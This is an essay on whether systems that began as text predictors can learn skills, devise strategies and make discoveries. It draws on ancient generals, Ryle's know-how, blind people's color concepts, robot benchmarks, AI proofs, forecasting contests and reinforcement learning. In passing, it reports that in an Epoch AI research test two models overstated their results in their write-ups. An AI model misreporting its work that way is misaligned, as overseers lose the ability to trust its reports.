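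Cicero knew Lucullus personally, and Plutarch wrote much later. But Plutarch's account is specific and includes failures, and Cicero had a reason to simplify. The *Academica* defends statesmen who study philosophy, and Cicero admits in it to a "desire to magnify their fame". Perhaps he meant only that Lucullus had never commanded a large army on land. If so, the story is about a man who already had experience of a siege and several naval campaigns, and who prepared for a bigger job by reading and asking questions. Many of the soldiers waiting for him were also veterans.

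Some of what Lucullus did next could plausibly have come from books. Seeing the size of Mithridates' army, he had prisoners brought in one at a time and asked each how many men shared his mess and how much food was left in the tent. He worked out that the enemy would run short within three or four days, so he avoided battle and stocked his own camp. This took arithmetic and a general idea about supply, both of which people can learn by reading.

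Henry Knox, who commanded George Washington's artillery in the American Revolution, has a similar reputation. He owned a bookstore in Boston and read widely about war. Mount Vernon's *Henry Knox* calls him a "self-taught pupil of military history" and says his grasp of strategy propelled him to high command. *Henry Knox*, a page from Mercer County, New Jersey, written in Knox's voice, goes further and has him say, "I never trained as a soldier".

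Henry Knox had practical experience with artillery before Washington chose him to lead it. According to the National Museum of the United States Army's *Henry Knox*, he joined a Boston artillery company called The Train as a teenager and gained "valuable experience" there. In 1772 he founded an offshoot, the Boston Grenadier Corps. He also liked to talk with the soldiers who came into his shop. By the time of his appointment, he had designed fortifications around Boston and directed guns at the Battle of Bunker Hill.

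Knox's reading surely helped, since a part-time militia company would not have taught him how to run an army's artillery. It may also have misled him once. At the Battle of Germantown in 1777, British troops held a stone mansion, the Chew House, and Knox insisted on capturing it. The delay gave the British time to reorganize. Timothy Pickering, an officer there, later recalled Knox arguing that it would be unmilitary to leave a castle in the army's rear. If Pickering remembered correctly, Knox applied a sound general rule to a house that the army could have gone around.

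### Strategists who failed

The Chinese idiom "discussing war on paper" refers to Zhao Kuo, a general of the state of Zhao. The historian Sima Qian, writing around 100 BCE, reports that Zhao Kuo had studied military texts since boyhood and could out-argue his father, a famous general. But his father told his wife that war is a matter of life and death, and that their son talked about it as if it were easy. When the king proposed to give Zhao Kuo command in 260 BCE, the minister Lin Xiangru objected that Zhao Kuo could only read his father's books and didn't know how to adapt. The king appointed him anyway. At Changping, Zhao Kuo abandoned his predecessor's defensive strategy and attacked. The Qin army pretended to retreat, then surrounded his army and cut off its supplies. Zhao Kuo died trying to break out, and by Sima Qian's count, Zhao lost 450,000 men.

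It is hard to know how much of this defeat to blame on books. The Qin commander, Bai Qi, was among the most successful generals of the age, and a more experienced opponent might have lost to him too. RTHK's *長平之戰* (*The Battle of Changping*, 2026), a lecture from Hong Kong's public broadcaster, warns that the casualty figure may be exaggerated and considers causes beyond the individual generals. By this period, states were drafting hundreds of thousands of men for wars that lasted years, and Qin called up boys as young as fifteen for this campaign.

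Zhao Kuo's mother also petitioned the king against the appointment, but for different reasons. In an early version of the story, on the Chinese Text Project as *Mother of Zhao General Kuo*, she compares him with his father. The father had served food to his companions himself and given the king's gifts to his officers. The son received his officers so haughtily that none dared look up at him, took the king's gold home, and spent his days looking for land to buy. Her complaints are about his character, and an experienced general could have had the same faults. 5000yan's *Zhao Kuo's Armchair Strategy*, a modern retelling of uncertain reliability, describes Zhao Kuo joining one of his father's campaigns twenty years earlier. If he did, he had more experience of war than the idiom implies.

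Sima Qian also had a literary purpose. The Japanese scholar Sugiyama (杉山) argues that Zhao Kuo's story is a kind of appendix to a chapter about admirable men of Zhao, and that it brings out the chapter's theme by contrast.

Cicero tells a story with the same moral in his dialogue *De Oratore*. The Carthaginian general Hannibal is living in exile at Ephesus, and his hosts invite him to hear a philosopher named Phormio. Phormio speaks for hours on the duties of a general and the whole art of war, and the audience is delighted. When asked for his opinion, Hannibal replies that he has seen many foolish old men but none more foolish than this one. Catulus, the character who tells the story, thinks it extremely arrogant for a man who had never seen an enemy or a camp to instruct Hannibal.

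In the anecdote, an expert judges Phormio but nobody tests him. Cicero doesn't report anything Phormio said, so we can't tell whether his advice was wrong or merely presumptuous. Catulus tells the story to mock Greek teachers of rhetoric who had never been inside a Roman court. Cicero could praise Lucullus in one work for learning war from books and ridicule Phormio in another because each story suited the argument around it.

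A story by the Italian writer Matteo Bandello comes closest to an experiment, because two men command the same soldiers on the same day. Machiavelli had published a treatise on the art of war in 1521. In the story, as Menetti recounts it in *Variazione del comico nella novella rinascimentale*, he tried one day in the summer of 1526 to arrange 3,000 infantrymen in the formations he had designed, and threw them into confusion for two hours. The commander Giovanni delle Bande Nere then put the exhausted men in order almost at once with the help of his drummers.

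Menetti discusses the scene as comedy and compares Machiavelli to Buster Keaton, so the details may have been shaped for comic effect. Machiavelli also had experience with soldiers, having organized a militia for Florence twenty years earlier. But the drummers are believable, because three thousand men can't hear one voice and a commander needs signals they already know. Someone could understand the formations perfectly and still lack the signals needed to get soldiers into them.

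### Knowing how and knowing that

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known account of what such people are missing. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he distinguished knowing that something is the case, such as that bishops move diagonally, from knowing how to do something, such as playing chess well. Someone can recite every rule and maxim of chess and still play badly, or play well without being able to explain how.

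As Ryle argued, some know-how can't consist of consulting a rule or a fact and then applying it. People consult rules well or badly, because they have to pick a rule that fits the situation. If picking well required consulting a further rule, then picking that one would require another, and nobody could ever begin to act. Lin Xiangru's complaint about Zhao Kuo was much the same, and so is the obvious criticism of Knox at the Chew House.

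Not all philosophers accept the distinction. In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue that knowing how to ride a bicycle is a kind of knowing that. On their view, you know that a certain way of riding is a way for you to ride. But they add that you must grasp this fact in a practical way, and reading a sentence about it may not be enough for that. Both sides can therefore accept that a person might read every manual and still be unable to ride.

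Ryle's distinction concerns what someone can do, not the medium in which they learned it, so it doesn't support the conclusion that text can give a language model only knowledge-that. Ryle thought that people acquire know-how largely through practice and correction. Next-token training involves constant prediction and correction, so it resembles practice more than it resembles the reading Lucullus did on his voyage.

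Training, though, gives the model practice at predicting text. If a skill consists of producing text, such as adding numbers, writing a contract or naming legal moves in Othello, this practice is close to the skill itself. But for a skill like drilling infantry, the model only gets practice at predicting descriptions of drill. Whether skill at predicting descriptions carries over to the activity has to be determined separately for each activity.

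In *De Oratore*, the orator Antonius says that even skills that consist of words take more than rules to learn. He considers the Greek teachers' rules harmless but obvious. One is that a speaker must decide what to say before saying it. He compares the schools to a parade ground and the courts to a battlefield. Teachers gave boys simple cases, such as that of a foreigner who breaks the law by climbing the city wall and then drives back an enemy attack. Real cases depended on wills, contracts, family relationships and the characters of the people involved.

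Antonius told a gifted young speaker, Sulpicius, to learn in the courts and take the orator Crassus as his model. About a year later the two faced each other in a trial, and Antonius found it hard to believe how much Sulpicius had improved. He also warned that poor imitators copy whatever is easiest. One had picked up another orator's facial contortions and broad accent but none of his force.

A base model's training partly resembles this method because it learns from an enormous number of real examples and hardly at all from rules. But a written speech preserves the orator's arguments and wording and leaves out the voice and the judges' faces. A base model also never argues a case itself or finds out whether it won.

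### Acting through other people

People can also use words to get results they couldn't produce alone. In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias describes visiting the sick with his brother, a doctor. Some patients refused to drink their medicine or let the doctor cut or cauterize them. Gorgias says he persuaded them when the doctor couldn't, using only rhetoric. He claims that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for a post as public physician, the assembly would choose the orator.

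Socrates gets Gorgias to agree that an orator would be more persuasive than a doctor only in front of people who know nothing about medicine. The orator doesn't need to understand health, only to seem to understand it to people who don't. Later Socrates compares rhetoric to pastry cooking, and says that if a cook and a doctor had to convince children which of them knew about good food, the doctor would starve.

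In this reply, Socrates denies that persuading the patients showed any knowledge of medicine, but he does not dispute that they took their medicine. The doctor had chosen the treatment and would carry it out, and Gorgias only had to persuade the patients to accept it. Plato probably invented the exchange, but both points apply to a system that only writes. Such a system can have large effects if people act on its words, but their doing so is poor evidence of knowledge about the subject.

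Zhang Yi, a traveling political adviser in China in the fourth century BCE, supposedly depended on speech even more. In Sima Qian's account, the household of a minister in the state of Chu accused him of stealing a jade disc and beat him severely. His wife blamed this on his studying and making speeches. He asked her to check whether his tongue was still there. She laughed and said it was, and he replied that his tongue was enough.

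Years later, as an envoy of Qin, Zhang Yi promised the king of Chu 600 li of land (about 250 kilometers) if Chu would end its alliance with the state of Qi. The king broke the alliance and sent for the land, but Zhang Yi told the king's representative that the offer had been six li. The furious king attacked Qin without his former ally and was heavily defeated.

Sima Qian wrote this account about two centuries later, and historians treat the stories about such advisers with caution. But even in this account, Zhang Yi needed more than skill with words. His promise was believable because he spoke for a powerful state with land to give away, and Qin's army won the war that followed. He had also spent years at various courts learning what rulers wanted, so this isn't a case of learning from words alone.

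People can exercise important skills entirely in words, as judges, editors and programmers do every day. It is harder to determine how much of what they know they could have learned through words.

### What people blind from birth know about color

Blind people's knowledge of color provides better evidence than the generals do. People blind from birth have never seen color and can't learn about it by touch, so they must rely on what other people say. Researchers can also ask blind and sighted people the same questions and compare their answers.

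*Consensus Paper* (2023), a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that people blind from birth often know how colors relate to one another. They judge red to be closer to orange than to green, for example, and know that people arrange colors in a circle. They can also reason about causes. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked blind and sighted people how likely it was that two things of the same kind would have the same color. Both groups thought this was more likely for two bananas or two stop signs than for two cars. They also gave similar explanations, such as that a stop sign's color helps it do its job.

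The blind participants were less likely than the sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. Words had given them an understanding of why things have the colors they do but left out some of the isolated facts, which is the opposite of what one might expect. A likely reason is that people seldom mention that a banana is yellow, while the explanations can be pieced together from many conversations.

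Language conveys some associations more weakly than others. Sighted people tend to judge red as heavier than yellow, and psychologists have debated whether such links come from perception or from language. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age made the same judgment, but to a lesser extent. Language therefore seems to carry part of the association, and seeing colors probably strengthens it.

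Beyond color, people blind from birth acquire concepts that strongly resemble those of sighted people, even for objects and events that most people learn about by seeing them. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of evidence on whether concepts depend on the body, contrasts these results with Aristotle's view that thinking is impossible without mental images.

These studies show that words can convey much of the structure of something a person has never perceived. But the people studied had four other senses and had spent their lives moving among objects and talking with people who could correct them. Someone who knows warmth, loudness and the feel of a surface already understands that things have properties that vary by degree, and can think of color as another such property. The generals also had experience to draw on. Lucullus already knew about slopes, horses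 and fear when he read about a charge down a hill.

The human cases can establish that someone who already has a body and experience can learn much of a skill through words, but not how much a system that started with neither could learn that way. This limit applies to the failures as well as the successes, so neither Zhao Kuo's defeat nor Lucullus' victories test what a language model can do.

The comparison is also uncertain because language models are trained on far more text than a person could read. Lucullus read for the length of a voyage. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need roughly 34,000 years to read the 2 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 2. A model might make up for some of its missing experience by comparing millions of descriptions of the same thing, which no human reader has been able to do. But more text wouldn't help with anything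 that none of the descriptions reveal.

### Language models in control of a robot

Bodily skill seems the hardest kind to get from text, and developers now test language models on it directly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* reported results from a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models controlled it by writing and running code. Each model was scored on ten household and light industrial tasks, with ten new scenes per task that each had a different room, lighting and layout.

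OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra was perfect on three tasks: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

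The piano and the abacus suit a system that is good with symbols, because the hard part is mostly working out which keys or beads to move. That explanation fits the conveyor task less well, since the robot has to seat a part properly and let go of it. Every model failed at laundry, which may be because it is soft and changes shape when the robot grips it, but the models did almost as badly with dishes, which are rigid.

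These results don't show what a system can learn about movement from text alone, because the models had to interpret images from the robot's camera and their training went far beyond next-token prediction on text. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post by a researcher at MIT, explains that agents such as Claude evolved from language models but now work with other kinds of data too. It also warns that these agents respond slowly and may be less reliable than conventional robot software.

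Results also depend on the software between the model and the motors. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. This is a little like Giovanni and the drummers, where the commander chooses the formation and relies on men who already know how to march.

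Artificial Analysis also let each model practice a task five times, in different scenes, before the scored episodes. The model could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code, and every scored episode started fresh from a copy of those files. Anything it learned by trying to play the piano or grip a plate could therefore help its later attempts only if it had put it in writing.

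## Can systems that began as text predictors devise strategies and new ideas?

A strategy is a plan for reaching a goal when the outcome is uncertain and other people will respond. Some management scholars think a system that learned from existing text cannot devise strategies or make scientific discoveries. They give more detailed reasons than "it only predicts the next token", and several have little to do with the training objective.

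### The argument that prediction looks backward

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Felin and Holweg argue that AI predicts from past data, while people can act on theories that the data don't yet support. They imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything written by then. Nearly all its texts on astronomy would put the Earth at the center of the universe, so its output would describe Galileo's view as delusional. According to Felin and Holweg, such a model can judge whether a claim is true only by how often its texts repeat it, and can't run an experiment to test it.

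Their main example is powered flight. Anyone who matched their beliefs to the evidence available before the Wright brothers succeeded would have given up. The scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out in 1888 that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that humans never would. The physicist Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also thought powered flight was impossible. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a flight attempt in 1896. Samuel Langley failed publicly twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wright brothers' success.

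Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 of being "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". Felin and Holweg call this a data-belief asymmetry, a belief that goes beyond or against the existing evidence. This belief led the brothers to study why earlier attempts had failed. They decided they had to solve three problems (lift, propulsion and steering), and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes. Their measurements showed that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high. In this account, the brothers started with a theory and used it to decide which data to collect.

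Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they chose a case in which the unpopular belief turned out to be right. They also say that future AI systems might be able to reproduce this kind of reasoning.

McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, gives two reasons why rare ideas are at a disadvantage in a language model's output. The model gives high probability to what its training texts say often, and the program that picks tokens usually discards the least likely ones. McBride also ranks a strategist's tasks by how hard they are for such a model. Summarizing what is known is among the easiest, and finding a true idea that contradicts several accepted beliefs at once is the hardest.

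McBride argues that language models "in their current architecture, will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs". One of McBride's examples is the iPhone. In 2007, Apple left out the physical keyboard, sealed in the battery, replaced the usual plastic screen with glass and used a slower network than its rivals. McBride argues that a model trained on text up to 2006 would have proposed an improved BlackBerry. Likewise, in McBride's view, a model trained on the physics of 1905 would have kept absolute time and the ether, both of which Einstein's special relativity rejected.

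McBride argues that telling a model to reject an accepted belief isn't enough, because nobody knows in advance which beliefs to reject or what to replace them with. Felin makes a similar point in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate. Recombining known ideas gives an astronomical number of possibilities, most of them useless, and Felin argues that it takes a theory to tell which ones are worth trying.

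### Objective, data or architecture?

These arguments rest on premises about different parts of an AI system.

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Training rewards matching what people wrote | Objective |
| The texts describe the past and mostly repeat accepted views | Data |
| Much of what strategists know was never written down | Data |
| The program discards unlikely tokens | Rule for picking tokens |
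| The model can't reason about causes | Computation inside the model |
| The system can't run experiments | Deployed system |

A transformer has no preference for common ideas before training, although McBride attributes this preference to the architecture. The model acquires it from the training objective and the data, and developers can change both without changing the architecture.

Training data do come from the past, but Felipe Csaszar, a professor of strategy who argues the other side of the debate in Chatterji and colleagues, points out that people also learn only from past experience. The Wright brothers had Lilienthal's records and watched birds, then added their own reasoning about causes and new measurements. Old data would therefore be a serious limit only for a system that could neither reason about causes nor make new measurements.

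The 1633 example also understates what the texts of the time contained. In 1627 Johannes Kepler had published planetary tables based on orbits around the Sun, and they were more accurate than earlier ones. In 1631 the astronomer Pierre Gassendi saw Mercury pass in front of the Sun, as Kepler had predicted. Training a model to predict the next entry in a log of observations would have favored Kepler's methods, even if the model repeated the popular opinion when asked about Galileo. How often texts repeat a claim affects what a model is likely to say about it, but doesn't determine what the model can work out from other evidence.

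A program that discards unlikely tokens can still produce unlikely ideas. Suppose a model writes a proof of 1,000 tokens and gives each one a probability of 0.9. Each token is the most likely choice at that point, so the program discards none of them. Yet the probability of the whole proof is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁶. A text that nobody has written before can therefore consist entirely of likely steps. McBride's argument works better for an idea that depends on one step with a very low probability, because the program may discard that step every time. Even then, a user can change the settings. Lin likewise attributes the bland voice of many chatbots to cautious instructions and low-temperature settings, neither of which is part of the model.

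That leaves the claims that these systems can't reason about causes or test an idea against the world. Both are about what the systems can do, so we can check them by looking at what the systems have done.

### New mathematics

In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help a stuck researcher but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025), though this changed within a year.

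In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart. With four points, for example, two equilateral triangles that share a side give five equal distances out of six. Erdős conjectured that for large n the number of equal distances can't grow much faster than n. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number does grow faster than that. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the consensus among mathematicians had been that the conjecture was true.

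In a paper published two months earlier, McBride predicted that models would fail to produce new ideas that contradict even one well-established belief, and described them as unreliable on unfamiliar proofs. The result is a clear counterexample. A defender could reply that "never" applied only to the architecture of the time and that newer systems may differ, but that would mean developers could remove the limit.

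Other results followed quickly. Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that a Google DeepMind system called AlphaProof Nexus settled nine more of Erdős' problems and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He also describes a further counterexample that people built almost entirely themselves but that the OpenAI model's work had directly inspired, so mathematicians had found an idea in the AI's proof worth reusing. In July an AI system disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a map made of polynomials can be reversed by another such map. Fortune (2026) reports that other people had verified the result by the next morning.

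In August OpenAI announced a batch of results, including one on parallel repetition, the question of how much harder it is for cooperating players to win many copies of a game at once than to win one. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Yuen (2026) recalls spending a couple of years in graduate school on the quantum version of this problem. The same batch raised the known lower limit on the number of arithmetic steps needed to compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square grid of numbers. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, found that result the most exciting.

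The strongest evidence of a new idea came in October, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version in Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, which roughly means that no fast way to do so is likely to exist. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. This is one expert's judgment, though she knew the existing constructions well.

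These results refute the claim that systems that began as text predictors can only restate or rearrange what people already know. They don't reach the far end of McBride's scale, because none of them replaced several basic assumptions of a science at once, as relativity did. People had also posed the problems. Felin and Holweg regard finding the right problem as a higher form of intelligence than solving it, and they give the example of the Wright brothers, who identified lift, propulsion and steering as the problems to solve.

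### Forecasts and business decisions

Strategy depends partly on judging what will happen. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the contest before. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots were in a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The professionals' lead had been 20 points a year before the spring 2026 round.

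The outcomes of these contests lie in the future, so a system can't have read the answers. University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes how Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde applied the same idea to business. They took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had started after the models' training data ended. Language models compared every pair of projects in both orders, a total of 870 comparisons, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers also tested 346 managers and three investors with MBA training.

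They then compared each predicted ranking with the final one, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The human forecasters scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and ordered about 79 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60 percent for the best human.

The task suits a system trained on text, since it mostly involves predicting which projects will appeal to a crowd reading their descriptions. The system also doesn't have to think of a project. And 30 projects are too few to test Felin's main worry, that prediction misses rare successes. In Chatterji and colleagues, Felin cites a study which found that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and predictive analytics shifted toward companies that resembled past successes and were less likely to back the unusual ones that became major hits.

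A business simulation comes closer to testing strategy, because each decision affects the choices available later. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, had 34 language models play Back Bay Battery, a teaching exercise in which the player runs a battery company for eight simulated years. The company earns about 80 percent of its revenue from an established technology and 20 percent from a new one. Every year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget between the two technologies. Heavy losses or repeated bad forecasts get the player fired.

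Published teaching materials explain how to win the exercise, so Allen and McDonald renamed the company, its products and its technologies, and rewrote the introduction. To check whether the disguise worked, they asked six models how to win the original and then the renamed version. Four gave detailed descriptions of the original, but none gave any useful advice about the renamed version.

The score combined total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology. Models from 2022 and 2023 did badly. Several models from around early 2025, including o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the average of 249 MBA students. But later, supposedly stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below it. They made good profits from the old technology and neglected the new one. In one run, GPT-5 proposed stopping all research on the new technology because it would take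 too long to pay off and didn't suit current customers.

This looks like the backward-looking bias that Felin and Holweg describe. But next-token training can't by itself explain why some models did better than the students and others worse, because all of the models began with it. The scoring may also have contributed, since the standard instructions asked for strategic decisions without saying how the results would be scored, and a model that put profit first was pursuing a reasonable goal. When Allen and McDonald told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, while o3-mini overinvested in it and did much worse. The comparison with students is approximate, because the students had been studying this kind of problem in class and played at home.

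In an older University of Cambridge experiment with 344 people, GPT-4o ran a simulated company better than human players by many measures but coped badly with unexpected events, according to heise online's *AI as boss*.

### Open-ended research

The weakest results come from research without a clearly defined answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI systems. Researchers had recently found a good one, which the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

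AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Epoch AI also tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model did any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

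A model can outperform people without having a new idea. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that optimized a small program used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The system's version ran more than 15 percent better than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task said its strategy was similar to that of the best human versions, "but executed better".

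McBride's description of models that stay close to familiar ideas fits this research fairly well, but not the mathematics. If next-token training imposed a general limit on new ideas, it should have appeared in both. One important difference is that a computer can check a proof, while judging a research project takes experts and time.

### What reinforcement learning changes

The leading systems of 2026 did not learn only by predicting text. After next-token training, developers also train them by reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. The objective is then to raise

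expected score = Σ p(response | problem) × score(response)

The sum covers every response the model could write. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected score is the probability of answering correctly. The formula doesn't include how often people have written such a response, so a correct proof that no one has written before scores as much as one from a textbook.

Suppose a model attempts a problem 100 times and succeeds once, so its average score is 0.01. A common form of reinforcement learning weights each response by how far its score is from that average. The successful response gets a weight of +0.99 and each of the others gets −0.01, so training strongly favors the approach that worked, even though the model used it least. Next-token training would instead favor whichever approach was most common in the training texts. Because current systems also undergo reinforcement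 learning, the premise that they were "only trained to predict" is false, and a limit derived from it wouldn't automatically apply to them.

Next-token training still matters, because it determines where reinforcement learning starts. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, only about one in 16,000 batches of 64 attempts will include a success. With no success to reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. It may still learn to solve it if easier problems first teach it methods that make success on harder ones more likely. In Chatterji and colleagues, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman adds that the usual methods aren't designed to take a model very far from its original distribution, because doing so makes training less stable. Hullman sees this as a reason to doubt that such training will lead to radical novelty.

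Tools let a deployed model get results that may not have been in any training text, for example by running a program or sending a proof to a checker. This partly answers the objection that a language model can't run experiments. In mathematics and computing, it can run tests that show whether an idea is wrong, much as the Wright brothers did with their wind tunnel. But the models in Epoch's October test could also run experiments, and they still fell far short of the human method. They apparently struggled to decide which ideas were worth testing, a step that Felin and Holweg think requires a theory.

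Business strategy provides much less usable feedback for reinforcement learning. A company may wait years to learn whether a strategy worked, and it can't try the alternatives under the same conditions. Hullman notes that for big decisions it isn't clear what the right answers to train on would be. Csaszar argues that AI can learn strategy only if people make it verifiable, for example by scoring predictions about product launches, and compares such tests to a loss function. *Can AI do strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, likewise predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure.

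This explanation fits the 2026 record, in which results were strong in mathematics and weak in open-ended research. Another possible explanation is that text captures more of mathematics than of most other subjects.

### Does it add ability or bring it out?

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model use abilities it already had more reliably. Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

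pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

for that problem, and the score for a test is the average over all its problems.

On a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves the first 10 percent of the time and the second 1 percent. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the base model's average success rate is 5.5 percent and the trained model's is 45 percent. With 500 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems at least once, which raises its average to 99.7 percent. The trained model's average rises only to 50 percent because it never solves the second problem.

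Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but with dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave the trained models' solutions a fairly high probability. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practiced it, made models find good solutions more efficiently but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could extend that range.

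If this is right, next-token training accounts for more of these abilities than critics of "text predictors" assume. Anyone who thinks a model's mathematical ability comes from reinforcement learning, and could never have come from prediction alone, would have to explain why the base model can find the same solutions.

One problem with pass@k is that a model given many attempts may simply guess the right answer. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one about 63 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found that the base models had usually reasoned correctly at least once. Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*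 (2025), counted an attempt only if another model judged its reasoning to be correct as well as its answer. By this measure, a model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on recent contest problems, even with many attempts.

Others replied that the training had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had been weak, and small or absent where it had been strong. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement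 learning from those of next-token training as cleanly as one starting from a base model would.

Pass@k also becomes less meaningful as k grows. A model that gives every token some probability would eventually write any proof if it had unlimited attempts, but this doesn't count as a capability because no realistic use allows unlimited attempts. Whether 500 attempts are realistic depends on the task. If a proof checker can pick out a correct attempt, a base model with a success rate of 1 percent is already useful. Having 500 business plans doesn't help a manager who has no way to test them. For such a task, raising the success rate on the first attempt adds a capability, even if the base model could have produced the same plan.

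The experiments also used models far weaker than those that proved theorems in 2026. To find out what reinforcement learning contributed to a result like the Unique Games proof, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem and tools, and a similar amount of computing.

### Models that stop at a date

Another way to separate these explanations is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it can make the discovery itself. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

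The year is well chosen because much of the raw material already existed. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein had calculated in 1911 that gravity bends starlight, though his figure was about half the one he reached in 1915. Researchers could score a model's theory by checking whether it gives the right numbers for Mercury and starlight, without having to judge its originality.

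Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained Ranke-4B, a family of models, on historical books and newspapers with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. Felin, in Chatterji and colleagues, treats these models as a real version of the 1633 thought experiment. Felin says such a model cannot reason about new problems or the future, but gives no test results to support this.

The 1913 version could take Hassabis' test, but a failure would mean little. It has 4 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 80 billion tokens, about 4 percent of what Meta used for Llama 2. Nobody would expect a model of that size to produce a new theory of physics, even if it had been trained on modern textbooks. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity, so the test would be a poor measure of ordinary human ability.

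A success would be much more informative, because it would directly contradict McBride's claim about relativity. But researchers would have to rule out leaks. A scanned book from 1905 may have an introduction added in 1960. The people who write the prompts and choose the training problems also know the answer and could unintentionally steer the model toward it, for example by asking a question that points out which assumptions to drop, which is help Einstein didn't have.

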